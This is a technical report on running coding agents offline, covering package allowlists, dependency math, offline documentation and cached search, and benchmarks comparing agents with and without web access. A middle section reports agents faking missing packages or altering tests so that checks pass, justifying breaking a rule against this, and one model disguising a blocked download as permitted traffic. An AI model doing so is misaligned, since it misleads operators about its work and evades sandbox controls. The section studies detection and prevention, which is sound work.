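Some installers download more files from outside the repository. Puppeteer, an npm package for controlling a browser, normally downloads a copy of Chrome when it is installed. If the sandbox can reach only the company's npm repository, this download fails. Turning off install scripts lets the installation finish, but the first attempt to open a browser will then fail.

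Python packages may also need software that isn't on PyPI. Building psycopg2, a driver for the PostgreSQL database, requires PostgreSQL's library and header files, which usually come from the Linux distribution. The operator then needs a controlled repository for system packages as well, and the agent needs permission to install from it. Psycopg2 has an easier solution, because its developers also publish a ready-built version that includes the library.

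When model weights, the large files of numbers that make up a trained model, are missing, the failure usually comes after installation. Transformers, a popular library for running language models, installs from PyPI without any weights and downloads them when a program first loads a model, so offline the installation succeeds but the program fails at that point. Most weights come from Hugging Face, a site that is not on OpenAI's preset list of common dependencies for Codex. An operator can copy the necessary weights into the sandbox, but has to know which model the agent will need. Datasets raise the same problem. The only Terminal-Bench task that the allowlist alone made impossible was counting the tokens in a dataset.

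### How complete does the repository have to be?

A repository with very few gaps can still fail many projects, because one missing dependency is enough to stop an installation. Suppose that a project needs n packages and that each is present with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that all of them are present is p multiplied by itself n times:

P(all present) = pⁿ

If each package independently has a 99% chance of being in the repository, a project with 60 dependencies will install about 55% of the time (0.99⁶⁰). With 10 dependencies the figure is 90%, and with 200 it is only 13%. For a project with 60 dependencies to install 95% of the time, each package would need about a 99.9% chance of being present.

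Assuming that gaps are independent is convenient but unrealistic. If a project needs 60 packages and each has a 1% chance of being missing, the share of complete projects could range from 40%, if no two gaps ever coincided, to 99%, if all 60 packages were always present or absent together. The true figure is probably above the 55% that independence implies, because a project in an unusual field tends to need several unusual packages, so gaps cluster.

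Operators can do much better by admitting whole dependency trees, each made up of a package and everything it requires, directly or indirectly. Suppose the project names 6 of its 60 packages directly, and each of those brings in 9 more. If reviewers always admit complete trees, and each tree is present with probability 0.99, the project installs with probability 0.99⁶, or about 94%. The reviewers still have 60 packages to check, but installation is more likely to succeed because they never admit a package without everything it requires.

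However, separate dependency trees can be incompatible. Older FastAPI releases set an upper limit on the Starlette version they accept. A repository could hold complete trees for both such a release and Starlette 1.0, but a project that needs both still couldn't install them. The operator can avoid this by resolving all of a project's dependencies together and admitting every entry in the resulting lockfile. The current project will then install every time on the systems the lockfile covers. Packages the agent tries to add or upgrade may still be missing, which matters for the Starlette task because it is an upgrade.

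### What agents do when they can't get a package

A human programmer who can't get a package might choose another one, write the missing function or ask a colleague. Writing the function is often reasonable if it takes ten lines, but less so if the package implements encryption or a file format the programmer has never seen. Programmers also write stubs, placeholders with the same name and functions as the real package but without its behaviour. A stub is useful in testing as long as everyone knows it is there.

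Agents rarely give up when something is missing. Davidovich and colleagues found that early stops rose only from 2.4% to 2.7% of runs under the strictest policy, and nearly all the additional failures were timeouts or wrong solutions. They also read 200 restricted runs of GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, on two tasks. The median cost roughly tripled on both, almost entirely because the agent built workarounds, such as compiling a set of tools from source or finding substitute data. The success rate held at 84% on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other, where failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

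Other agents keep retrying. *Terminal Agents* (2026) describes a SetupBench run in which the agent had to set up Prometheus, a monitoring program written in Go. The agent alternated between download commands, proxy settings, checksum settings and longer timeouts, but never got the project to build. The operator pays for every attempt. A clear error message, such as "this package is not approved", would probably prevent some of them, since an ordinary network error suggests that another try might work.

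The most worrying way an agent can respond to a missing package is to fake it. Matter, a student at Uppsala University, built small projects that each needed a package the agent couldn't legitimately obtain, for example because it was on a company server the agent couldn't reach. The tests could pass only if the agent faked the package or changed the tests. In the first experiments, which used several models, agents did one or the other in almost every run, and the set-up software still reported success. Most agents never opened the file that explained where the package came from.

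An explicit rule against writing replacements helped only somewhat. With the SetupX agent and Alibaba's model Qwen3.5 Plus, all 16 runs without the rule produced a fake, as did 15 of 24 runs with the rule in the prompt. Some agents mentioned the rule and then justified breaking it. One wrote that creating the package was "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

The sandboxes in these experiments had network access, which could help. When Matter removed components from three real projects, SetupX found the correct ones in public sources and restored them. An agent in an offline sandbox could not have searched those sources.

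Stronger models also fake packages, though apparently much less often in ordinary tasks. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Gemini 3.8 Flash invented checksum entries or edited stored packages in 3 of the 642 tasks. Claude Opus 5 and Inkling, an open-weight model, each forged a version of a package that it couldn't download. In another run, Gemini disguised a request for a Go package as traffic to its own model, the one connection that the sandbox permitted, but the sandbox refused the request. These counts don't show how often models fake a package when one is missing, because the images already contained what most tasks needed.

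A fake package can be worse for a company than a failed task. If httpx is missing in the Starlette upgrade, the agent could write a small `httpx` module that reports every request as successful. Tests that check only for success would then pass even if the service no longer started.

### Getting agents to report the gap instead

Matter then built a simpler agent to find out what would make models report a missing package. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with passing tests, which in this experiment meant the agent had cheated.

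| What the agent received | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No rule and no reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| The tool and a general policy against cheating | 16 | 5 |
| The tool and a policy that also forbids replacement packages | 2 | 0 |
| An instruction in the prompt to stop and explain, and not to write replacements | 3 | 0 |
| A similar instruction and the tool, with the run ending after a report | 0 | 0 |

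Adding a reporting tool alone didn't help, because neither model used it until the instructions called for it. Naming the forbidden behaviour made the largest difference. Qwen also seems to have needed a clear way to stop. With only the instruction in the prompt, the 13 runs in which it didn't cheat continued to the 60-step limit. The rules caused no false alarms on a control project whose dependencies were available, and both models set it up every time.

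The result didn't transfer easily to existing software. Matter added the same instructions to Repo2Run, another set-up agent, but it still cheated in all 16 runs. The cheating stopped only after Matter also gave the model a proper reporting tool and replaced Repo2Run's prompt, which heavily emphasized passing the tests. The samples are small and cover two models and two missing packages, so the exact numbers may not hold elsewhere. But the results suggest that an operator who restricts packages should check what behavior the agent's standing instructions encourage.

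Operators can also catch fakes after the work is done. Dan and colleagues apply the agent's code changes to a fresh copy of the image and run the tests there. All the forged packages described above passed in the agents' own sandboxes but failed in the fresh copy, because the forgeries were not among the code changes. A stub that an agent adds to the project itself would pass this test, so Dan and colleagues also search the changes for large new folders that imitate an outside library and for checksum entries for packages that the image doesn't contain.

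## How can an agent read documentation and code without the live web?

After installing Starlette 1.0, the agent still needs to learn how to use it, because the model was trained on the older version. The agent can't search the web for a migration guide, but an operator can put much of what a programmer would look up online in the sandbox, and some of it comes with the package.

### Reading the installed code

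When the upgraded service fails to start, Python reports that Starlette received an unexpected argument, `on_startup`. The agent can open Starlette's code in the folder of installed packages and see which arguments it accepts now. One is `lifespan`. Its type definition (a note in the code about what kind of value an argument takes) shows that it should be a function that returns an asynchronous context manager. This is a Python object with code to run on entry and exit. A capable model can probably write the new start-up code from the type definition.

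Python's `help()` function prints a class's arguments and any description its author wrote beside the code. Command-line programs usually list their options when the agent runs them with `--help`. Both kinds of help text come from the installed version, so the agent can't be misled by a page about a different one.

How much the agent can learn this way depends on the package. JavaScript packages often contain minified code that is barely readable, though many also include separate type definitions. The prebuilt version of Psycopg2 contains machine code compiled from C, and for that part the agent can read little more than names and short descriptions.

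Even readable code usually leaves out the reasons for a change. Suppose the service also uses a helper package whose new version renames the function `load_session` to `open_session`. The old name causes an error, so the agent searches the package's files, finds `open_session` with the same arguments, and changes every call. The tests pass, but the maintainers renamed the function so that everyone would check their code, because callers now have to close each session themselves. The agent's changes don't do this, so the upgraded service slowly runs out of database connections.

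The agent might have noticed this by reading the whole function, but pip deleted the old version during the upgrade, so the agent had nothing to compare the new one with. If the controlled repository still has the old version, the agent can download it into another folder and compare the two. The comparison would show the change in behaviour, but probably not the reason for it, which maintainers normally explain in release notes or on GitHub.

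### Manuals that come with the package

Most Python packages install little documentation beyond a short introduction, but Next.js, a JavaScript framework for building websites, has included its full manual since version 16.2. According to the Next.js guide to coding agents, an agent can read these files without a network request, and upgrading the framework also updates them. The code change that introduced them, *Ship bundled docs in next and generate AGENTS.md in create-next-app*, added a build step that copies the project's documentation folder into the package, so the code and the manual come from the same state of the project.

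This also preserves mistakes. If the maintainers correct a misleading page the day after a release, the installed copy remains wrong until the next upgrade. The package leaves out Next.js's pages about individual errors. For some errors, Next.js prints a short list of possible fixes and a link to a page that compares them in detail. An offline agent can still pick a fix from the list, but without reading the comparison.

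For version 16.1 and earlier, Next.js provides a command that downloads the matching manual into the project. In an offline sandbox, the operator has to run it during set-up.

### Getting the agent to open the manual

Agents often ignore documentation that they could read. In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals*, Vercel, which develops Next.js, tested agents on features too new to be in the models' training data. Vercel first supplied the documentation as a skill, a bundle of instructions and files that an agent can load when needed. In 56% of cases, the agent never loaded it.

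Explicitly telling the agent to use the skill raised the loading rate to over 95%, but small changes in wording affected the results. In one test, an agent told that it must load the skill wrote a correct web page but missed a required change to the project's configuration. When told to explore the project first, the agent got both right.

Vercel then put an index of the manual in AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions that many coding agents read at the start of a session. The index lists the documentation files, so the agent still has to open the right one. With it, the agent passed all of Vercel's tests, compared with 79% for the skill with explicit instructions. Vercel suspects the index works better because the agent no longer has to decide whether to look for documentation. But Vercel also added an instruction to rely on the documentation rather than on training, so it is unclear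 how much the index itself contributed.

Vercel compressed the index from about 40 KB to 8 KB because it takes up space in every prompt. That size is manageable for one framework, but similar indexes for a project's 60 dependencies would total 480 KB, or very roughly 120,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process. Codex also limits how much of AGENTS.md it reads, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Telling the agent where the manuals are and giving it a way to search them is more practical when there are many packages.

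### From a web page to a passage in the prompt

A documentation snapshot can cover packages that come without a manual. The operator has to build the snapshot and make it searchable, and a mistake at any stage can leave the agent with the wrong passage or none.

The operator collects documentation by copying pages from websites or, preferably, by taking the documentation files from each project's code repository. Copying a website can produce empty pages if the site loads its text with scripts. Some projects make collection easier. Next.js, for example, offers every page as plain text and publishes an index with most pages' last-modified dates, so an operator can fetch only what has changed. The operator also has to decide what counts as documentation. If a snapshot includes Starlette's manual but not its release notes, the agent can learn how `lifespan` works but may find no mention that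 `on_startup` has been removed.

Each page needs a label with the package version it describes. Websites often show only the latest manual, so a copy made in the wrong month describes the wrong version, and the text may contain no sign of this. For Starlette 1.0, for example, it is safer to take the files from the commit that the maintainers marked as the 1.0 release. A company with one service on Starlette 0.x and another on 1.0 needs both manuals and has to keep them separate.

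Whole manuals are too long to put in a prompt, so the software splits pages into passages, often at headings or after a few hundred words. A bad split can separate an example from the warning below it. If the split falls between the start-up and shutdown code in a `lifespan` example, the agent may retrieve only the start-up code and write a service that never closes its database connections.

**Indexing and searching.** A keyword index records which passages contain each word. Search software normally gives rare words more weight, for example with this formula, where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word:

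weight = ln(N / n)

Keyword search gives rare words more weight. In a snapshot of 1,000 passages, a word like "lifespan" that occurs in 10 of them gets a weight of 4.6, while "application", which occurs in 500, gets 0.7. Keyword search works well for exact names and error messages, but an agent that knows only an old name, such as `on_startup`, may find nothing in a manual for 1.0.

The alternative is to search by meaning. A model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It converts the agent's question in the same way, and the software ranks passages by how closely the two lists, q and d, point in the same direction:

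similarity = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

A search for "run code when the service starts" can then find the `lifespan` page even though the wording differs. But the 0.x and 1.0 manuals use almost the same wording in many places, so their passages get almost the same score. The software should therefore filter by version before ranking. Many systems combine keywords and embeddings. An agent that can run commands can also skip the index and search the files directly with `grep`, a standard text-search program. This needs no upkeep but matches only the text the agent types.

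The harness adds the best-matching passages to the prompt, like any other tool output. If the harness returns five passages and the useful one ranks sixth, the agent has to search again, but it may not detect that anything is missing. Codex has a setting that limits how much of each tool result it keeps in the conversation, so a long result may lose its end. The model can also ignore a correct passage and write older code learned in training, or follow malicious instructions planted in the documentation.

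### Searching the company's own code

If another team has already moved a service to Starlette 1.0, its code contains a working `lifespan` function that fits the company's conventions. The team's commit messages and review comments may also explain what went wrong. For internal packages, such code and comments may be the only documentation, and the public web would not help.

An agent can search the project it is working on without network access, including past versions if the sandbox has the full history. To search other projects, it needs copies of them or a connection to an internal search service. The operator then has to decide which code the agent may read, because an agent with access to every repository can expose more if something goes wrong.

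Internal code is also biased toward older patterns. Just after Starlette 1.0 comes out, nearly all of the company's services still use `on_startup`, so a search for examples will mostly return the pattern the agent has to replace.

### Stored copies of the public web

Cached web search covers far more pages than an operator could collect. OpenAI offers a version called offline web search to certain ChatGPT workspaces, including some business, school and government ones. If a page isn't in OpenAI's index or cache, ChatGPT can't retrieve it, even if the user supplies the exact address. OpenAI suggests uploading the document, pasting in the text, or using live search if the workspace permits it.

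OpenAI doesn't guarantee when it will refresh any particular page. A page can be missing or out of date because it is new or rarely visited, or because the site blocks crawlers, requires a login or loads its text with scripts. Results may not include the date OpenAI stored the page, so an agent reading a stored page about Starlette may not be able to tell whether the page predates version 1.0 unless the text mentions a version.

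Models' training data tends to cover new releases and obscure packages least, and pages about them are also the most likely to be missing from the cached search index. Cached search probably helps most with common questions, which a strong model can often answer without it.

Coding agents and developer tools differ in whether they search stored or live pages by default. According to OpenAI's *Config basics*, Codex searches stored pages by default, but the default changes to live search when the user gives commands full access to the machine. A developer who turns off Codex's sandbox because the agent already runs in a container can therefore get live search without asking for it. Setting the search mode explicitly avoids this, and a company can enforce a mode for all its staff.

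Codex's indexed search might help with the Starlette upgrade. Its queries run live, so the short extracts in the results could mention a change made yesterday even if the agent can't open the page. Vaughan notes that operators can't add addresses to the list of pages OpenAI's server approves, so a company can't use this mode to guarantee access to a particular manual.

OpenAI's tools for building agents have the opposite default. OpenAI's *Web search* guide for the Responses API, its main interface for requests to models, describes a setting that limits search to stored content. An older version of the tool ignores this setting and searches live, so an operator should check which version an agent uses. OpenAI's *Web search* page for the Agents API, which runs whole agent sessions, describes a similar choice.

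| Tool | Date of documentation | Default | Other options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex on the user's machine | June 2026 | Cached, or live with full access | Indexed, live or off |
| OpenAI Responses API | Undated | Live, if the developer adds the search tool | Stored content only |
| OpenAI Agents API | September 2026 | Live, if the developer adds the search tool | Cached or off |

A tool that uses a cache may still access the live web. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a tool that lets Claude open web pages and stores the results to save time and repeated requests. This cache isn't a security restriction, and pages missing from it presumably come from the live site. The tool can also return old content. In Classmethod's *The story about how Claude's Web Fetch tool doesn't necessarily return the latest information*, Claude cited the right page but insisted that a limit in Slack was 101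 rows and 10,000 characters, while the live page gave 201 rows and 20,000 characters. The cache was the most likely cause, though the author didn't prove it. Developers who use the tool through Anthropic's API can bypass the cache in versions dated March 2026 or later.

Restrictions on one product may not carry over to another, even from the same company. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* describes a ChatGPT setting that limits browsing to stored pages for people at high risk of attack. The setting doesn't affect network access in Codex, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is locking down parts of ChatGPT to reduce data theft risks*, so a company that uses both has to configure Codex separately.

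### Coverage, upkeep and licences

The table compares what each substitute gives the agent and what it requires of the operator. It omits a short index in the agent's instructions because an index only helps the agent find documentation that is already available.

| Source | Coverage | Freshness | Version match | Upkeep | Licence limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installed code and help text | Every installed package, with few explanations | As of the installed release | Exact | None | Those of the package |
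| Manuals inside packages | The few packages that include one | As of the installed release | Exact, apart from errors in the manual | None | Usually those of the package |
| Documentation snapshot | Whatever the operator collects | As of the snapshot date | Good if the tags are right | High | Different for each source |
| Internal code search | The company's own code | Usually current | Mixed | Low if a search service exists | Few for the company's own code |
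| Cached web search | Much of the public web | Varies by page, with no guarantee | Poor | Almost none | Different for each page |

Installed code is the best starting point because it needs no upkeep and always matches the version in use. A snapshot is worth maintaining mainly for packages that many projects use and that change faster than models are retrained. For less common packages, cached search takes less work, but the agent should check the results against the installed code.

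Licences affect both storage and use. Many open-source projects let anyone copy their manuals, but a commercial supplier may restrict copying or put its documentation behind a login. Stack Overflow publishes its answers under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit and requires people who share adapted versions to use the same licence. Those terms may matter little to a company that keeps a private copy, but they could apply if an agent pastes code from an answer into a product the company sells. OpenAI lists content with licence restrictions among the risks of giving Codex internet access, and those restrictions still apply to a stored copy.

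### What still needs a live connection

Suppose Starlette 1.0 has a bug that breaks `lifespan` on one operating system, and someone reported it on GitHub yesterday. The agent's tests fail even though its code is correct, so it may keep rewriting the code. It could find the bug by reading Starlette's source, but it wouldn't learn that the maintainers have already posted a workaround. Snapshots and cached pages will rarely include such a recent report. Indexed search might show an extract of it, if the search engine has indexed the page.

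The agent also can't learn a service's current state from stored documentation, which describes only how the service should behave. If a test calls a hosted database and gets no response, the database may be down, the password may have expired, or the sandbox may be blocking the connection, and these can look identical from inside the sandbox. To find the cause, the agent needs either a live connection to the service or someone outside who can check.

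A small GitHub repository may also be missing from every source the agent has, because no crawler has stored it and no colleague has downloaded it. If the project's instructions tell the agent to copy code from that repository, someone has to fetch it. A developer may be able to do that in two minutes during the day, but an agent running overnight has to wait or work without the repository. The operator can reduce the delay by telling agents to list the exact pages and repositories they couldn't reach, so that someone can add them before the next run.

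## How much worse do agents perform without live lookup?

Few experiments have run the same coding agent with and without web access. In the two largest, search changed average results very little. The differences were much larger in tests of features the model had never seen, such as the changes in Starlette 1.0. An operator's loss therefore depends mainly on how many tasks need information that is in neither the model nor the sandbox.

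### The same agents with and without search

*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test with current models. Its 26 tasks are engineering projects, such as speeding up a database or designing an electric aircraft, with time limits of 4 to 18 hours. Five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, attempted every task eight times without web access and eight times with tools for searching and reading a copy of the web dated 1 October 2026. Agents couldn't download packages in either condition.

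Search raised the average score by 0.003 on a scale where 1 is roughly the best attainable result. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.011 to 0.018, so the true effect could be a small gain, a small loss or nothing. The models had plenty of room to improve, since they closed only 12% to 42% of the gap between the starting solution and the estimated best one in the benchmark's main results. Those runs also had search and cost $25 to $76 each in model charges, depending on the model.

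However, agents used the web in only 13% of the runs that offered it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a task an agent finishes without using a tool doesn't measure the tool's value. If search affects only the runs that use it, the gain in those runs could still be as large as about 0.14 (0.018, the top of the confidence interval, divided by 0.13).

Cole and colleagues therefore told Opus and Sol to research earlier work before writing any code. On five tasks, 79 of the 80 runs with this instruction searched the web, but the average score was the same as for runs with a matching instruction and no web access. The confidence interval for the difference, from −0.035 to 0.035, rules out a large average gain on those tasks.

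The run records suggest an explanation: agents often named the right method before searching for it. In a review of 363 runs that used the web, retrieved material changed the final result in 110 and helped in 72. Of the 180 retrieved ideas that reached a final result, 132 also appeared in the same model's offline runs. Much of the remaining help came from small facts about the local setup. In one run, Opus had already planned a program for a new graphics chip. It looked up the exact syntax of an instruction and had a faster working version nine minutes later.

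These tasks may understate the value of search in ordinary work, because the designers accepted only tasks that stayed hard after an engineer had adapted what was already public. For *BeyondSWE*, Chen, Meng and colleagues (2026) instead looked for programming tasks that need outside information, and collected 500 from 246 public projects. They ran eight models in OpenHands, an open-source harness, and then added tools for searching and reading web pages. A blocklist kept agents from looking up the original fix. Search raised the average score of seven models by 0.3 to 2.6 points and lowered the eighth's by 0.7.

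The table gives the eight models' average score for each type of task. The score is the share of tests passed for whole projects and the share of tasks solved for the other types.

| Type of task | Tasks | Without search | With search | Models that did better / worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixes that draw on other projects | 200 | 41.8 | 43.1 | 4 / 3 |
| Fixes in scientific and engineering software | 72 | 31.9 | 35.3 | 6 / 1 |
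| Adapting a project to a new dependency version | 178 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 5 / 3 |
| Writing a whole project from a description | 50 | 53.5 | 54.1 | 5 / 3 |

The third row most closely matches the Starlette upgrade. The sandbox already had the new version of the dependency, and the agent had to adapt the project's code to it. Search added little more than one point, perhaps because the agent could read the installed code. The largest gain was in scientific and engineering software, but that row has 72 tasks, so each is worth 1.4 points.

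How an agent uses search may matter more than whether it can search. *BeyondSWE* also ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, with search available in both conditions. A prompt that encouraged searching nearly tripled the number of web searches and raised the average score from 48.5 to 56.7. This is only one model, and the prompt may also have helped in other ways. Telling agents to do research had no such effect in *OWE-Bench*, where what was missing was usually engineering work rather than a published fact.

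### How offline was the offline condition?

Neither experiment exactly reproduces the choice an operator faces. *OWE-Bench* compares stored pages with no pages, so it can't show what live search would add. *BeyondSWE*'s blocklist also covered shell commands, which suggests that agents without the search tools could still reach the network in other ways. If they did, the comparison understates how much worse agents would perform in a sealed sandbox.

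Researchers can also leave a connection open by accident. In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), a team turned off Codex's built-in web search but later discovered that a separate tool, included with Codex's app connections, still offered it. Agents had tried to use that tool in 15 of 8,424 runs. The team excluded all five blocks of runs in which this happened and turned off the app connections. Operators who turn off only the search setting could also leave web search available.

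*EverydayBench* (2026) covers general digital work rather than programming. On 25 of its tasks, Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 32% both when it could only search and when it could also control a computer, for example to sort and filter results on a page. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that operating live websites helps much beyond search for most such tasks.

### Features that the model has never seen

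Documentation makes a much larger difference when the test covers things the model doesn't know. In Vercel's evaluation on new Next.js features, the agent passed 53% of the tests without documentation. Adding a documentation index to AGENTS.md raised this to 100%, while providing the documentation as a skill made no difference unless Vercel told the agent to use it.

Without documentation, 84% of the agent's projects built successfully, but only 63% behaved correctly. An agent that guesses at an unfamiliar feature can therefore write code that builds but contains errors that only show up in testing.

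Vercel was testing its own framework, with tests it wrote and revised itself. It doesn't name the model or give the number of tests, although all the percentages fit a set of 19. With so few tests, small differences mean little. For example, Vercel suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, because the share of projects that behaved correctly fell from 63% to 58%, but in a set of 19 that drop is a single test.

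Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations* (2026) gives results for twelve combinations of model and agent on 21 tests. On average, they passed 64% of the tests without documentation and 88% with it. According to a footnote, the 88% includes the additional tests that passed with documentation. If Next.js reran only the failed tests, the 88% would still count any tests that agents passed without documentation but would have failed with it, and some of the gain may come from the second attempt.

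Documentation for an established framework seems to add much less. For *Agents on Rails*, Kryukov and Petrov (2026) wrote 21 tasks for Ruby on Rails, a web framework that is more than twenty years old. Each task has a ready-made solution in one Rails feature that the task description doesn't name. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 73% of its runs. When given Rails guides and reference pages, it used the intended feature more often, but its success rate barely changed.

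Letting Luna reason for longer helped far more. From a starting cost of $0.91 for all 63 runs, the high setting raised its success rate to about 86% for $1.36, and the next setting up raised it to 89% for $2.34. An operator worried about losing lookups could therefore compare the costs of more reasoning and of maintaining documentation, at least for well-known software.

The Rails result also shows that documentation can improve an agent's code without changing the number of tasks solved. The tests accepted any code that behaved correctly, including code the agent wrote from scratch to do what Rails already does, which the company would then have to maintain.

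*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) reaches a similar result for files that describe a project to the agent. Across 288 runs of two agents on 17 real tasks, the files made no measurable difference to correctness. The researchers attribute the agents' failures to weak implementation rather than missing knowledge about the project. However, the experiment could only rule out differences larger than about 10 to 15 points, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

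### What the correct page adds, and what a search finds

Researchers studied the use of documentation in code generation before agents were common. *DeepGroundRepair* (2026) describes an early system, DocPrompting, that retrieved relevant documentation for a model before it wrote code. The benefit of such a system depends on how much the correct page would help and how often the search finds it.

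Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Meet API Documentation*, measured the two separately. An API (application programming interface) is the set of functions a library offers to other programs. The researchers built 1,017 tasks from four less common Python libraries and 139 from Pandas, a very popular data analysis library. Each task gave a model code with a missing function call, along with the output the code should produce, and asked it to fill in the call. The model received either no documentation, the top five pages from a keyword search, or only the correct page. The table shows average success across four models for Pandas and for Ibis, a less common library for querying data.

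| Library | No documentation | Five pages from search | Correct page only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibis | 19.3% | 57.1% | 74.2% |
| Pandas | 56.3% | 80.0% | 91.0% |

For Ibis, the correct page raised success by 55 points and the search results raised it by 38. For both libraries, search provided just over two-thirds of the gain from the correct page. In some of the remaining tasks, search missed the correct page, and in others the model had the correct page but used a function from a different one. One task needed `starts_with`, but the search also returned the page for `ends_with`, and the model used that.

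These gains are close to an upper limit, because the correct page contained the example the researchers had used to make the task. In a smaller test with 133 functions from Ivy, a machine learning library, they put a different example on the page. The correct page still raised success from 41–56% to 66–83% across the four models. Removing the example raised success further for every model, since models tended to copy details from it that didn't fit the task.

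The models were fairly small and, unlike agents, could not run their code or open the installed library before answering. Python's `help()` function often prints much of the same reference material, so an offline agent would probably lose much less than the 38 points that search added for Ibis.

Another group of benchmarks tests whether models write code for the right version of a library. *GitChameleon* (2024) contains 116 Python problems, each for a specific library version, and checks the answers by running them. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025) applies this kind of test to multi-step agents, commercial coding assistants and models given retrieved documentation.

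The original benchmark covers versions that were already in the models' training data, so the difficulty is telling those versions apart. A company that keeps one service on Starlette 0.x while moving another to 1.0 will have this problem for years. Upgrading to a version released after training is a different problem, because the training data doesn't contain the correct answer. Telling the agent which version the project uses may be enough when the training data covers both versions, but it can't supply information about a release that came out after training.

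### When a lookup matters most

Live lookup helps most when the information an agent needs is public but is in neither the model nor the sandbox. Four kinds of task often seem to need such information, though the evidence for them varies.

The Next.js tests show that a model can fail often on features released after its training. But a manual stored as local files closed the gap, so an agent can do without the live web if it has the information locally. The weeks after a release are the hardest time for an offline agent, because the operator may not have updated the snapshot yet.

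Without documentation, the models in Chen and colleagues' API study solved 18% to 41% of tasks on the less common libraries, compared with 56% on Pandas. An operator is also less likely to have stored documentation for a library that only one team uses, so the agent may have neither knowledge of the library nor a manual to consult.

Blocking the web doesn't hurt an agent's performance on a private interface that has no public documentation, but the agent could do much worse if the sandbox leaves out the interface's internal manual. None of these experiments measures how much worse.

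**Obscure errors and small technical facts.** None of the experiments isolates these either, but the *OWE-Bench* runs include examples. On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol lacked the exact form of some functions in DuckDB, a database, and had working code minutes after looking them up. An offline agent might eventually have worked them out by trial and error, in which case the restriction would have added time and expense without lowering the success rate.

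### When a lookup makes the result worse

*BeyondSWE* compared scores with and without search for 32 combinations of model and task type, and search lowered the score in 10 of them. Some of these drops are probably due to chance, but the researchers also traced individual failures to the way agents used search.

In one task, the agent had to repair a testing tool for Django, a Python web framework. The project used an old version of Django, but the agent assumed a newer one, searched for information about that version, and changed a function to follow a pattern that didn't work in the installed one. It could have avoided the mistake by checking the installed version first, which needs no network access.

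Another agent needed to know how the program repo-review groups its checks into "families". The top search result was relevant, but others were about architectural design software and a legal document service, which also use the words "family" and "review". The agent fell back on a generic way of registering a plugin, so the program loaded the same plugin twice and a test failed.

Search can also return a relevant page that isn't precise enough. In a task about fetching weather data, the agent looked for the source code of the server that supplies the data but got its help page instead. The page said users could request data with "just a timestamp". The agent took this literally and left out a parameter in some requests, but missed special cases that the server's code handles. An offline agent wouldn't have had the help page, so this failure shows a limit of search more than a harm from it.

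In Chen and colleagues' API study, search results helped much more often than they hurt. For the larger of the two Qwen models, they fixed 45% of the tasks on less common libraries and broke about 4%. The review of web use in *OWE-Bench* found no case where retrieved material made the final result worse, but three runs lost at least two hours on ideas from the web that they later abandoned.

Looking things up also makes the prompt longer in every later round. If an agent opens a 10,000-token page with 50 rounds left, the model processes 500,000 extra tokens unless the harness shortens or removes the page. Providers usually charge less for repeated text, but the page still competes with the project's own code for the model's attention. *DeepGroundRepair* cites earlier research in which irrelevant context made generated code worse. It also describes DAG++, which retrieves documentation selectively,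 depending on whether the function exists and how confident the model is.

### Do stronger models need documentation less?

Stronger models fail fewer tests without documentation, so they have less to gain from it. The table shows some of Next.js's results from March 2026.

| Model | Without the manual | With the manual |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 95% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 100% |
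| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57% | 86% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 52% | 62% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 19% | 52% |

Across all twelve models, the four that scored highest without the manual gained about 17 points from it, and the other eight gained about 27. But strong models also seem to make better use of what they read. Claude Opus 4.6 failed six of the 21 tests without the manual and none with it, while MiniMax M2.7 failed ten without it and eight with it.

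*BeyondSWE* gives no sign that the need for search is disappearing. It includes older and newer models from six developers, and for five of them the newer model gained more from search. For example, DeepSeek's older model lost 0.2 points with search, while its newer one gained 2.6. Alibaba was the exception, as two older Qwen models gained more than 2 points each and the newer one lost 0.7. These differences are small enough that chance could explain many of them.

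The newest models have little room to improve on some framework tests. *AI Agent Evaluations* is Nuxt's test of how well agents use its JavaScript framework for building websites. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 97% of the tests on its first attempt and all of them within four. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, passed only 55% within four attempts. Nuxt doesn't compare runs with and without documentation or state what the agents could look up, so we can't tell whether the newer models knew the answers or were better at finding them.

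A new model will usually know about last year's releases, but its knowledge starts going out of date when training ends. Stronger models may still handle unfamiliar versions better because they are better at working out how a package behaves from its installed code. If so, live lookup will matter less over time for software that the agent can inspect. Being better at reading code won't help much with a remote service whose code the agent can't see.

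### How much does overall success fall?

An operator can estimate the total loss from the share of tasks that need unfamiliar documentation and the drop in success on those tasks:

overall loss = share of tasks × drop in success

Suppose 15% of tasks need such documentation, and success on them falls from 80% to 45% without it. Overall success then falls by 0.15 × 35 = 5.25 percentage points. If a documentation snapshot covers 80% of those tasks and works as well as live lookup on them, a fifth of the loss remains, or 1.05 points.

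These numbers are only illustrative, but a drop of 35 points is plausible for unfamiliar features because it lies between the average difference of 24 points in the Next.js table and the 47 points in Vercel's own test. The share of tasks that involve such features is harder to guess and affects the result just as much, as the table shows when the drop stays the same and the share changes.

| Share of tasks that need unfamiliar documentation | Loss without any documentation | Loss with the snapshot |
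|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.75 points | 0.35 points |
| 15% | 5.25 points | 1.05 points |
| 50% | 17.5 points | 3.5 points |

A team maintaining an old service with familiar libraries might be near the top of the table, while one that spends its time on upgrades like the Starlette one could be near the bottom.

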